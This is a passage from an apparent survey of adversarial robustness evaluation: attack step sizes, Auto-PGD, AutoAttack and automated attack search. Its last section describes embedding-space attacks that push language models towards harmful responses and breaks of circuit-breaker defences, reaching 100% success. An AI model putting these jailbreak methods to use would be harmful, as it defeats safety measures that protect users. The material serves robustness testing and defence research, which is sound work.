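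The fall from 27.9% to 0.6% may be partly due to a difference in networks. Kannan and colleagues told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figure came from different networks, which they had not released. The loss curves are better evidence that the extra steps mattered. Engstrom and colleagues found that PGD generally needed more steps on the defended network than on an ordinary one, but accuracy still fell to roughly 0% on both.

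Mosbach and colleagues add that this network was trained with the ordinary classification loss on original images only, and that the perturbed copies were used only in the pairing penalty. Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining pairing with adversarial training, so the result doesn't settle how well the recommended version works. The Tiny ImageNet comparison is more useful for judging that.

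Even a well-tuned PGD attack can miss errors on such networks. Brendel and colleagues tested a logit-pairing network at a radius of only 0.0015, or about 0.38 on the 0-to-255 scale. With settings chosen by a search that ran each one five times, PGD reduced accuracy to 53.3%. Their own attack, which starts from a misclassified image and follows the boundary between the classes towards the original, reduced it to 42.5%.

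### How much a single good setting loses

Logit pairing is an extreme case. In an ablation by Brendel and colleagues, a single parameter value did only about 4% worse than eight, which suggests that evaluators can often manage with far less than a full grid. The ablation used 1,000 images, six networks and up to 1,000 steps, and covered PGD, the group's own attack and an older attack by Carlini and Wagner that looks for the smallest successful perturbation.

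The 4% appears to be the loss from keeping one well-chosen value for each network, because Brendel and colleagues go on to say what happens when all the networks must share a value. Their own attack then lost nothing more, but the Carlini-Wagner attack lost another 16%. They give no such figure for PGD. The Carlini-Wagner attack also lost almost 50% of its performance when its main parameter was moved ten times away from its best value. PGD was less sensitive but still suffered badly from very small steps. An evaluator who has tuned the step size for a network can therefore drop the other values with little loss, but the ablation doesn't justify using a default step size without tuning.

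On a well-trained network, even the tuning may gain very little. Carmon and colleagues found their best step size in the middle of the range they tried, and all nine combinations of step size and step count gave accuracies within a point of each other. They also ran two attacks from earlier work, each with 20 steps and a single run:

| Network | 20 steps of 0.007 | 20 steps of 0.003, from the original image | Tuned attack: 40 steps of 0.01, 5 runs |
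|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues' own | 63.1% | 63.1% | 62.5% |
| An earlier adversarially trained network | 55.8% | 56.6% | 55.4% |

The tuned attack required ten times as many gradients and lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 1.2 points. Using more restarts, with twenty runs instead of two, lowered it by only 0.4 points.

Larger attacks might still find more errors. The rival network that lost 4.5 points to an attack with 1,000 restarts was also adversarially trained, and its accuracy had barely changed under attacks of ordinary size. The 1,000-restart attack covered only a tenth of the images, so the choice of images could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. Carmon and colleagues warn that far more steps or restarts might lower their own figure further.

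The best step size at one radius may not be the best at another. *RAID* (2025) describes a set of adversarial images for testing programs that detect AI-generated pictures. Its attacks used the combined gradients of several detectors to try to fool one that had been left out. With ten steps at a radius of 8/255, a step size of 0.01 fooled the left-out detector 64.8% of the time, compared with 57.6% for 0.03 and 40.1% for 0.05. At 16/255, 0.03 was best, with 78.7%, and the other two step sizes gave 69.8% and 73.2%. Ten steps of 0.01 cover 0.10, which is enough to cross the allowed range of 0.063 at the smaller radius but not the range of 0.125 at the larger one. Using 0.01 instead of 0.03 at 16/255 would have lowered the attack's success rate by at least 5.5 points.

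### Ten steps against two hundred on 42 networks

The broadest of these measurements comes from Huang and colleagues (September 2026). They took 42 pretrained image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features, froze their weights, and trained a linear classifier on each to recognise 100 of the ImageNet classes. The encoders cover most of the familiar designs, and all came from ordinary pretraining, without a defence against attacks.

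Huang and colleagues tested every network on the same 994 images, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 with pixel values between 0 and 1. They ran their pooled attack, with its two step sizes and five restarts, first with 10 steps per run and then with 200. Survival is again the share of initially correct images that the network still classified correctly under attack.

Survival fell the most for ViT-B/16, from 60.1% to 8.4%. It fell by at least 20 points for 17 of the 42 networks, including 12 where it fell by at least 30. DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2.0 points. Its architecture is similar to that of ViT-B/16, but the two were trained on images in different ways, so architecture alone is a poor guide to how many steps an attack needs.

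The extra steps could also reverse a ranking. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and counted any wrong label as a successful attack. After 10 steps, DeiT3 ViT-B/16 classified 74.0% of its images correctly and EfficientNet-B0 60.7%. After 100 steps, DeiT3 ViT-B/16 fell to 55.7% and EfficientNet-B0 to 58.0%.

A weak attack can also understate an improvement. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 to make it more robust, which raised survival from 61.2% to 73.1% under the 10-step attack and from 8.3% to 37.9% under the 200-step attack. The 10-step attack overstated the original model's robustness more than the fine-tuned model's, so the measured gain was 11.9 percentage points instead of 29.6.

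For most of the pool, 200 steps seem to have been nearly enough. Increasing to 500 steps barely changed the networks' ranking by how much they had lost, and lowered ViT-B/16 only a little further, to about 6%. The main drawback was that attack time rose from 2.15 to 41.03 processor-hours. These figures make more sense as totals than as the per-network range described in an appendix, because their ratio of 19 is close to the twentyfold increase in steps.

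### Drift, and which networks to test further

Survival after 10 steps did not predict which networks would collapse by 200. Huang and colleagues found a Spearman's rank correlation of −0.006 between survival after 10 steps and the loss from 10 to 200 steps. This correlation is 1 if two measures put the networks in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated.

They found a much better predictor in the results of the same 10-step attack. For one image, let M be the margin, meaning the correct class's score minus the score of its closest rival. Three other quantities describe how the margin shrinks:

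- L is the largest fall in the margin that the gradient at the original image predicts within the allowed region.
- $D_1$ is the fall that a single full-size step in that direction actually produces.
- $D_K$ is the fall that PGD finds with K steps.

The drift is then

$$\rho_K=\frac{D_K-D_1}{L}.$$

It measures how much more damage PGD did than the single step, relative to the damage predicted from the gradient. Dividing by L allows comparison between networks whose scores have different scales.

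Suppose two images both start with a margin of 3 and end a 10-step attack with a margin of 0.4, so both survive. For the first image, L is 2.6 and a single step lowers the margin by 2.6. PGD does no better, so the drift is 0. For the second, L is 2, and a single step lowers the margin by only 1.2, while PGD lowers it by 2.6. The drift is therefore 1.4/2, or 0.7. Both images count the same in a survival rate, but on the second, PGD gained a lot by changing direction between steps, and more steps may well lower the margin by another 0.4.

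That interpretation has some support. On 600 images, Huang and colleagues split each PGD perturbation into a part along the first gradient and a part perpendicular to it. Drift had a rank correlation of 0.982 with the damage from the perpendicular part. High drift therefore mostly means that the direction of greatest damage turns away from the first gradient, and a short attack has few steps in which to follow it.

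The median drift after 10 steps had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later loss in survival. Eight of the networks show the pattern:

| Network | Median drift after 10 steps | Survival lost between 10 and 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-S/16 | 0.16 | 2.0 points |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.18 | 3.4 points |
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | 0.41 | 11.4 points |
| DeiT3 ViT-B/16 | 0.43 | 15.5 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.49 | 17.6 points |
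| ConvNeXt-T | 0.57 | 30.5 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.68 | 51.7 points |
| Swin-B | 0.94 | 45.4 points |

An evaluator with limited computing time could use drift to decide which networks to test with the long attack. The 11 networks with the highest drift, out of 42, are all among the 17 that lost at least 20 points. The 11 with the highest survival rates include five of the 17, and 11 chosen at random would include 4.5 on average. If the networks take about equally long, testing all 42 with 10 steps and then the 11 with the highest drift with 200 steps takes about 13 processor-hours instead of 41, but misses six of the 17. Extending the long attack to the 21 networks with the highest drift would still miss two.

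The correlation held up in most of the checks. It was 0.882 on 11 networks that Huang and colleagues had held back, and 0.819 under the ℓ∞ norm. It fell to 0.717 when the 10-step attack used one restart instead of five. The exact strength of the relationship is uncertain because many of the 42 networks are closely related, and when Huang and colleagues resampled whole families to account for this, the 95% interval ran from 0.42 to 0.95. They also compared their predictor only with measures taken at a single step count. An evaluator could instead use how fast survival was still falling between 5 and 10 steps, which is simpler and might predict just as well.

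Drift is less informative about networks trained to resist attacks. Huang and colleagues compared four such networks with ordinary counterparts of the same architecture, and none of the four had lower survival at 200 steps than at 10. This fits the small changes Carmon and colleagues saw, but the test was easy. It used a radius of 0.25, a twelfth of the standard ℓ2 radius for ImageNet, and the robust networks' margins were very large compared with the damage the gradient predicted. Testing the same networks might take many more steps at a radius where attacks can succeed.

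### When a default is enough

A default attack gave nearly the same accuracy as the tuned one when the network had been trained on perturbed images and the attack could move a pixel across its allowed range. Both conditions held for Carmon and colleagues' network. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 16, the default attack could not move a pixel that far, and the network's accuracy appeared more than twice as high as under the tuned attack.

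Default PGD settings greatly overstated the robustness of networks trained with a logit penalty but not to classify perturbed images, and of many ordinary networks at very small radii. These overestimates cannot be recognised from the default accuracy alone. Logit squeezing's 70.6% is plausible for a decent defence, and ViT-B/16 looked more robust under the default settings than many networks whose accuracy fell much less under the fuller grid.

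Detecting a large error takes little compute, however. One run with five times as many steps, each much larger, would have exposed logit squeezing, and a fall of 30 points is obvious on a hundred images. Finding an error of a few points may take hundreds of restarts and the whole test set, but such errors matter mainly when two defences are close in robustness.

A result that stays the same as the attack gets longer may still overstate robustness. Rajhans and Khawarev tested a phishing detector built from decision trees, whose output stays constant over small regions of the input and then jumps. They attacked it with ZOO, which estimates the gradient from the effect of tiny changes to the input. Accuracy averaged over the perturbation radii was 0.920 whether ZOO took 20, 50, 100 or 200 steps, because a tiny change usually leaves the output unchanged. Square Attack, which tries random changes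 and keeps those that help, lowered the average to 0.362.

None of these studies measures how often published figures are badly wrong. Mosbach and colleagues and Engstrom and colleagues chose logit pairing because its claims were striking and its evaluation looked thin. The pool of 42 networks is broader, but almost nobody had claimed that those networks were robust, and Huang and colleagues chose a radius at which survival varied widely between them. The finding that 17 of the 42 (40%) lost at least 20 points therefore applies only to that pool at that radius. Estimating the share of published defences with a similar error would require re-testing a random sample of them with the same large grid.

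## Attacks that choose their own settings

A hand-made grid includes a strong attack only if someone thought to add its settings, and Kannan and colleagues' grid contained no strong attack. Several newer methods make some or all of these choices for the evaluator. Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size, so the evaluator chooses only the step count. AutoAttack runs four attacks with settings fixed in advance. Search programs still fit the attack to each network, as a grid does, but an algorithm picks the settings.

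### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein introduced Auto-PGD in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. They object that ordinary PGD keeps one step size throughout, whether or not the loss is rising and however many steps remain. Auto-PGD starts with large steps, which explore the allowed region, and shortens them when progress stalls:

1. Begin at a point in the allowed region with a step size of 2ε, enough to carry any pixel across its whole range.
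2. Take an ordinary PGD step from the current point $x_t$ to a candidate z. Then combine three quarters of that move with a quarter of the previous one, which is the momentum term: $$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+0.75\,(z-x_t)+0.25\,(x_t-x_{t-1})\big).$$
3. Keep a record of the point with the highest loss so far.
4. At each checkpoint, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the highest loss has not risen since.
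5. After halving, go back to the point with the highest loss and continue from there.

The first checkpoint comes 22% of the way through the run. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In a 100-step run, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If the step size halves at all eight, it shrinks from 2ε to ε/128.

The second condition for halving the step size catches cycles. A run that repeatedly climbs for three steps and falls back on the fourth can pass the 75% test with no net gain in the loss.

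In the earlier one-dimensional example, the loss peaks at 0.3, the allowed region runs from −1 to 1, and plain PGD with a step size of 1 alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Auto-PGD starts from 0 with a step size of 2. Its first three steps land on 1, −0.25 and 0.375, and the model is wrong at 0.375. This success was partly luck. If the model were wrong only between 0.29 and 0.31, the run would miss the error and settle into a cycle between about −0.43 and 0.43. Only half of the steps in that cycle raise the loss, so at the first checkpoint Auto-PGD would halve the step size and return to 0.375. Further halvings would bring it closer to 0.3.

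Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks, giving each attack the same number of steps. The six versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. The table gives average robust accuracy for Auto-PGD and for the fixed-step version that was most often the best. Each row uses one of three losses, which the next part explains.

| Loss that the attack raises | PGD, steps of ε/4 with momentum | Auto-PGD | Networks on which Auto-PGD beat all six |
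|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| Difference of logits ratio | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

Adjusting the step size automatically lowered the average by one or two points. An evaluator who ran all six versions and pooled the results example by example would probably close some of that gap, at six times the computation. Changing the loss made a bigger difference, up to 5.5 points for Auto-PGD, and a grid of step sizes and step counts doesn't vary the loss.

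Auto-PGD also makes it slightly less convenient to test convergence. Its checkpoints depend on the planned length of the run, so the first 100 steps of a 200-step run are not the same as a 100-step run. Each length therefore has to be run separately, which fixed-step PGD doesn't require.

### The loss that the attack climbs

A gradient-based attack maximizes a surrogate loss, which is a smoother substitute for the error rate. It cannot use the error rate itself because each prediction is either right or wrong, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The usual surrogate is cross-entropy, which can fail when the network's logits are large.

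Take a network with two classes. Let $z_y$ be the logit of the correct class, $z_r$ the logit of its rival, and p the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$(1-p)\,(\nabla z_r-\nabla z_y).$$

If the correct class's logit leads by 2, its probability p is 88% and the factor 1 − p in the gradient is 0.12. Multiplying both logits by 100 leaves every predicted label the same, but the lead becomes 200 and 1 − p falls to about 10^−87. The smallest positive number that the usual 32-bit format can hold is about 10^−45, so the computer stores zero. PGD normally uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient does no harm. But the sign of zero is zero, so PGD does not move, whatever its step size and step count.

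One published CIFAR-10 defence in Croce and Hein's tests had 81.3% accuracy on unaltered images, and Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss lowered it only to 79.7%. The gradient of that loss was zero for almost every pixel. With a different loss, Auto-PGD lowered the accuracy to 41.2%.

The margin loss avoids the vanishing factor by using the logits directly:

$$\max_{i\ne y} z_i - z_y.$$

It is positive when some other class outscores the correct one and negative when the correct class leads. The point with the highest margin loss is therefore mislabelled whenever any point in the run is, which isn't true of cross-entropy with more than two classes. Multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies the gradient by 100, and PGD ignores that. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme enough rescaling could in principle still cause trouble, so they divide by another difference of logits. With $z_{(1)}$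 and $z_{(3)}$ for the largest and third-largest logits, their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5. If they are 500, 300 and 100, it is still −0.5. The formula needs at least three classes.

On individual networks, the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than the DLR loss did, and never more than 5 points lower. DLR is therefore the safer choice for someone who can run only one loss, although running both is better.

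### One rival class at a time

The margin loss can also send an attack in the wrong direction, because it always targets whichever rival class is currently closest. Suppose an attacker can vary one number, δ, between −1 and 1. Rival B's logit minus the correct class's is −1 + 0.8δ, and rival C's is −1 − 1.2δ. This difference never exceeds −0.2 for B, so the attack can succeed only with C, for which it reaches 0.2 at δ = −1. But whenever δ is above 0, B is closer, so PGD moves towards δ = 1 and fails. One random start succeeds half the time, and at least one of two succeeds 75% of the time.

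Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) avoid this trap in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* by attacking each rival class separately. Their MultiTargeted attack raises $z_t - z_y$ for one rival class t, then starts again with the next, and counts any wrong label as a success. In the example, two runs are certain to find the error. The paper proves that the attack will also find any error that exists in a network whose logits are linear within the allowed region. Every local maximum of each difference $z_t - z_y$ is then a global maximum, so following the gradient leads to it, and an error exists only if at least one of these maxima is positive. With C classes, C − 1 runs are enough.

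They also tested a million random linear classifiers with three classes. PGD with two random starts found an error for 96.2% of the inputs that had one, but for only 92.4% when just one wrong class was within reach. A more robust network leaves fewer wrong classes within reach, so PGD should miss existing errors more often on stronger defences.

Real networks are only roughly linear, and the results depend on how close to linear they are. In the table, both attacks used the same number of gradients per image (180,000 on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 million on MNIST). Gowal and colleagues tuned PGD by grid search over its optimiser, loss and step sizes.

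| Network | Tuned PGD | MultiTargeted | Worst case per example, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.18% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.05% |

On CIFAR-10, attacks using the new loss found errors that tuned PGD had missed, and one run per rival class worked better than hundreds of ordinary restarts. On MNIST, tuned PGD was slightly stronger. Gowal and colleagues found that the MNIST network is far from linear near the test images, so random starts matter more there than the choice of loss.

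The choice of loss can also affect how two models compare. An adversarially trained ImageNet network with extra denoising layers looked more robust than one without them under ordinary PGD, but the two looked about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

Gowal and colleagues also recommend a step-size schedule that starts at 0.1, drops to 0.01 halfway through the run, and drops to 0.001 after three quarters. The initial step is more than three times the usual CIFAR-10 radius. Unlike Auto-PGD, the schedule cuts the step size at fixed times, whether or not the loss is still rising. They suggest using it with Adam, an optimiser that scales each pixel's step by the recent size of its gradients, as a starting point for tuning. They found the common recipe of sign updates, cross-entropy and a constant step of about ε/10 suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tested over the previous year.

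### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines these ideas with two attacks that work differently.

| Attack | What it does | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Raises the loss within the radius | 1 run of 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Aims at nine rival classes in turn | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| FAB, targeted | Looks for the closest point that each of nine rivals wins | 9 runs of 100 steps |
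| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help, without gradients | 5,000 queries |

AutoAttack targets nine wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them. On datasets with more classes, it targets the nine that the network scores highest on the original image. Its settings are the same for all datasets, networks and norms, so an evaluator can't weaken the attack by choosing them badly.

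Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent conference papers and found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one. The reduction was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. The robust accuracy of one MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero. Across the 46 networks in the main table, the median reduction was 3.9 points. For the exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which had taken 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

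This is the closest thing to an estimate of how often published figures are badly wrong, and it suggests that about a quarter of those in papers from that period were. The sample isn't random, though, because some researchers never answered the request for a model and others could not supply one.

Carmon and colleagues' network is the most instructive case, because they had evaluated it carefully. AutoAttack lowered its robust accuracy from 62.5% to 59.5%, even though their grid was almost flat and so seemed to have converged. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy accounts for 0.8 points of the drop, and targeting each rival class with the DLR loss accounts for nearly all of the rest. A flat grid shows that the settings it varies no longer matter much, but the search may still have missed adversarial examples.

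The choice of loss made a modest difference for most networks. The two Auto-PGD attacks came within five points of each other on 34 of the 46 networks, but the targeted DLR attack was more than eight points stronger on ten.

On what appear to be the three networks in the MultiTargeted table, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 88.50%, 44.04% and 53.08%. These figures are within about 0.3 points of the best results in that table, and AutoAttack used a small fraction of the computation.

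### Searching for an attack automatically

Fixed settings can't suit every defence. A³, the search program described in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, builds an attack for each network it tests. It can choose among eight attack algorithms, their parameters and several losses. It can also remove a layer that blocks the gradient, or replace that layer's derivative with an approximation.

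A³ first looks for the version of the network that is easiest to attack. It then tries 64 attack settings on 100 images, using the results so far to decide which setting to try next. It keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one setting is left. To add a second and third attack, it searches again using only the images on which the earlier attacks failed.

One experiment isolates the effect of tuning by allowing only four older attacks, including PGD, each with its standard loss. Across nine networks, robust accuracy was on average 5.5 percentage points lower under the tuned attack than under the best of the four with default settings. The largest drop was 17.7 points, from 35.0% to 17.3%, although the paper's text gives it as 17.3 points. On the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, tuning lowered robust accuracy by 0.1 points. PGD was the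 winning attack on seven of the nine networks.

With the full range of choices, A³ found an error rate at least 3 points higher than AutoAttack did on 10 of 24 defences. On five leading adversarially trained networks, it improved on AutoAttack by at most 0.08 points. The finished attacks ran faster than AutoAttack on those five, but the total time was longer once the search was included. A search like this therefore helps mainly on unusual defences. The search method seems to matter less than the options available to it, since picking settings at random scored only 1.3 points worse on average.

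Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, apply a similar idea to a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works. At each step, the attack shrinks its radius if the current point fools the model and widens it if not. The loss, the optimiser and the step-size schedule are all interchangeable. For each combination, the program works as follows:

1. Run the attack with a few random settings and record the median size of the perturbations it finds.
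2. Fit a statistical model that predicts this median for untried settings and gives the uncertainty of each prediction.
3. Run the attack with a setting that looks promising or whose result is very uncertain, add the outcome to the data, and repeat.

A grid search tests poor settings as thoroughly as good ones, whereas Bayesian optimisation moves away from the poor ones. Using it, Mura and colleagues found smaller perturbations than competing attacks did on 12 robust models. The search has to be repeated for each new model. It also minimises the median perturbation size, which is the radius at which half the images are misclassified, so the setting it selects may not be the strongest at a radius such as 8/255.

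### Comparing attacks with the best of a pool

Nobody knows the true distance from an image to its nearest error, so nobody can score an attack against it directly. *AttackBench* uses the best available substitute. It runs every attack on every image, keeps the smallest successful perturbation for each image, and treats the resulting curve of accuracy against radius as the reference. Let $A_a$ be the area under one attack's curve, $A^\star$ the area under the reference curve, $\rho_0$ the accuracy on unaltered images, and $\varepsilon_0$ the radius where the reference curve reaches zero. The attack's score is

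$$\frac{\rho_0\varepsilon_0-A_a}{\rho_0\varepsilon_0-A^\star}.$$

If ρ₀ is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10, an attack that never succeeds has an area of 9 and scores 0. If the reference area is 3, an attack with an area of 3.6 scores (9 − 3.6)/(9 − 3), or 90%.

The benchmark covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks and allows each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Under the ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10, targeted Auto-PGD scored highest, at 97.6%. The basic iterative method, PGD's predecessor, scored 94.6%, and the one-step attack scored 62.9%. No attack that came first under any norm had a fixed step size. None of these attacks reached 100%, so even the best single attack missed perturbations that others found.

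The same attack could score very differently in different software libraries, so reporting only "Auto-PGD" leaves out important information. One version of Auto-PGD for the ℓ1 norm scored about 26% on CIFAR-10, while the original scored 90.9%. The weaker version made five random starts by default and used up its passes before it could try smaller radii. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original code scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97%. Most of that gap is probably because the original used cross-entropy and the other used DLR.

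A score of 100% would mean that an attack matched the pool, but the whole pool could still miss an error. This is a real possibility on networks with masked gradients, because AttackBench includes only gradient-based attacks.

### What evaluators use in 2026

AutoAttack is still the default. Scionis and colleagues call it the de facto standard, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool. RobustBench ranks its networks by it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) and *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also use it.

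Whether anything beats it depends on the norm. Scionis and colleagues built ensembles of minimum-norm attacks by repeatedly adding whichever run improved the results most for each extra pass through the network. They chose the ensembles on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 passes per image, they obtained these results at AutoAttack's usual radii:

| Norm | Networks where the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack | Average change in robust accuracy on the 13 test networks |
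|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 29 of 30 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ1 | 20 of 30 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 13 of 30 | 0.2 points higher |

Under ℓ2, AutoAttack now looks somewhat weak. On one ImageNet network, the ensemble reduced accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack, and even the version with 4,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 test networks. Under ℓ∞, the norm used for most published CIFAR-10 figures, AutoAttack was still slightly better on average, usually with fewer passes. The new ensembles rely entirely on gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that they don't faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients.

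### Attacks without gradients and attacks made for the defence

Auto-PGD can adjust its step size, but like every grid or schedule of PGD, it depends on the gradient for its direction. AutoAttack therefore includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. On a CIFAR-10 defence with a published accuracy of 52.4%, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 40.0% with cross-entropy and 32.3% with targeted DLR, FAB broke no images, and Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.4%.

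A gradient-free attack can also outperform gradient-based ones where the gradients are sound but the loss has many peaks. Square Attack was the strongest or tied for strongest of the four attacks on all nine MNIST networks. On the network from Mądry and colleagues, it reduced accuracy to 88.56% with 5,000 queries, close to the 88.21% that tuned PGD reached with 1.8 million gradients.

One gradient-free attack with a fixed number of queries may not be enough. In the *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* tests, one defence kept 64.9% accuracy against AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack. A³ did little better with a limit of one second per image. With 30 seconds, it selected NES, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at many nearby points, and accuracy fell to 17.7%. That attack took 38 hours, compared with under three for AutoAttack.

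Other defences have to be tested with an attack that takes account of how they work. Some add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, so an attack has to fool the classifier without triggering the detector. AutoAttack left one such defence with 77.6% accuracy. The defence's designers had already reduced its accuracy to 31.6% with purpose-built attacks, and A³ reduced it to 26.9% with a sequence of eight attacks. Against another defence with a detector, A³ left 3.1% accuracy and a hand-made attack left 0%. A³ did best there with a fairly weak version of PGD, because stronger attacks made the classifier so confident that the detector rejected the inputs.

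Designing an adaptive attack takes skill, and a defence's own designers often fall short. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* used nine different losses to break all 13 defences it examined, although each had come with an adaptive attack by its designers. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimal test for a new defence, to which an evaluator should add attacks that target the defence's mechanism.

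## The same evaluation inside language models

PGD needs an input that it can change by small amounts. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, with no intermediate values between them. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "robust" as an example. An attacker can change one of its letters or swap in a near-synonym, but neither change is certain to raise the loss. Testing every combination of substitutions is also infeasible, because a 20-word sentence with ten alternatives for each word has 11^20 versions, or about 7 × 10^20.

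### Perturbing the embeddings

A language model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding. The steps after that have usable gradients, so an evaluator can add a perturbation to the embeddings and optimize it with PGD.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, give each token of the prompt its own perturbation $\delta_i$, with an ℓ2 length of at most ε. Let E(x) be the embeddings of the prompt x, and let ŷ be an output that the attacker wants. The update is

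$$\delta_i\leftarrow\Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta_i}\log p(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta))\big),\qquad \varepsilon=c\,\bar n,$$

where $\bar n$ is the average length of the model's token embeddings and c is a chosen fraction. Xhonneux and colleagues used fractions from 0.05 to 0.1 and ten steps. If the average length were 2 (an invented figure), a fraction of 0.05 would give a radius of 0.1.

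The step size needs care because the update uses signs while the radius is an ℓ2 length. A sign step changes each of an embedding's k numbers by α, so its ℓ2 length is α√k, or 64α when k = 4,096. An evaluator who carried over α = ε/4 from ℓ∞ attacks on images would take steps sixteen times as long as the radius. The reach condition for a run from any starting point becomes Kα√k ≥ 2ε.

A limit of ε on each token also allows a larger total perturbation on longer prompts, up to 10ε over 100 tokens. A limit on the whole prompt is therefore a different threat model, and evaluators should state which one they use.

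The number of steps matters as much as it does for images. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, ran embedding attacks on requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and measured how often they succeeded:

| Steps | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6% | 24.5% | 18.6% |
| 2 | 16.5% | 31.0% | 39.3% |
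| 5 | 32.4% | 59.9% | 41.4% |
| 10 | 35.6% | 72.1% | 49.3% |

Most of these figures have a margin of error of about five points. Even so, Llama-2-7B looks easier to attack than Qwen2.5-3B at two steps and much harder at ten. The success rate on Qwen2.5-3B was still rising steeply between five and ten steps, so ten steps were not enough for the attack to converge.

### A radius with no perceptual standard

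People can see whether a photograph has visibly changed, but they can't tell from a perturbed embedding whether the text still means the same thing. In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) argue that no ℓp norm can define a meaningful change to text. They instead measure closeness with a second model and allow a paraphrase if that model places it within a set distance of the original. This limit is based on meaning, but its reliability depends on the second model.

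*AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolbox for testing language models, raises the separate objection that realistic attackers can usually write almost any prompt they like, so a limit on distance from some original prompt has little to do with what they can do. Without a standard radius, the most informative result is a curve of success rate over many radii, which also lets the evaluator check that the rate never falls as the radius grows.

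### What the attack's loss measures

For a text classifier, PGD raises the cross-entropy of the correct label, as it does for images. A model that writes text predicts one token at a time, and its loss on a response y of T tokens is

$$-\log p(y\mid x)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

An untargeted attack raises this loss for a desirable response, which makes that response less likely but does not determine what the model writes instead. A targeted attack lowers the loss for an output the attacker chose, often only a short opening phrase that signals agreement. Some attacks do both at once.

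A lower target loss doesn't guarantee that the model will produce the target. Suppose the target has ten tokens and the model always writes its most probable next token. Attack A gives the first target token a probability of 1% and each later one 99%, for a total loss of 4.7. Attack B gives every target token 55%, for a total loss of 6.0. A has the lower loss, but the model almost certainly starts with a different token and so doesn't produce the target. Under B, it writes the whole target. The gap between loss and error is wider here than with ten image classes, because one early token can change everything after it.

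A model may write the whole target without going on to show the behaviour being tested. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) saw this in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, when they re-tested circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to produce incoherent text when its internal state looks harmful. The original embedding attack started from a row of identical letters. With that start, the defended models wrote the target phrase and then more of the same letter, so the attack achieved its objective but the output was useless.

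Schwinn and Geisler changed the attack's starting point to an ordinary instruction and replaced plain gradient steps with sign steps at the same learning rate. They then also collected a response after every five steps, 20 per request, and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. A second language model, the judge, classified the responses as harmful or not.

| Attack on the circuit-breaker models | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
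|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New update rule and start | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 responses judged | 100% | 100% |

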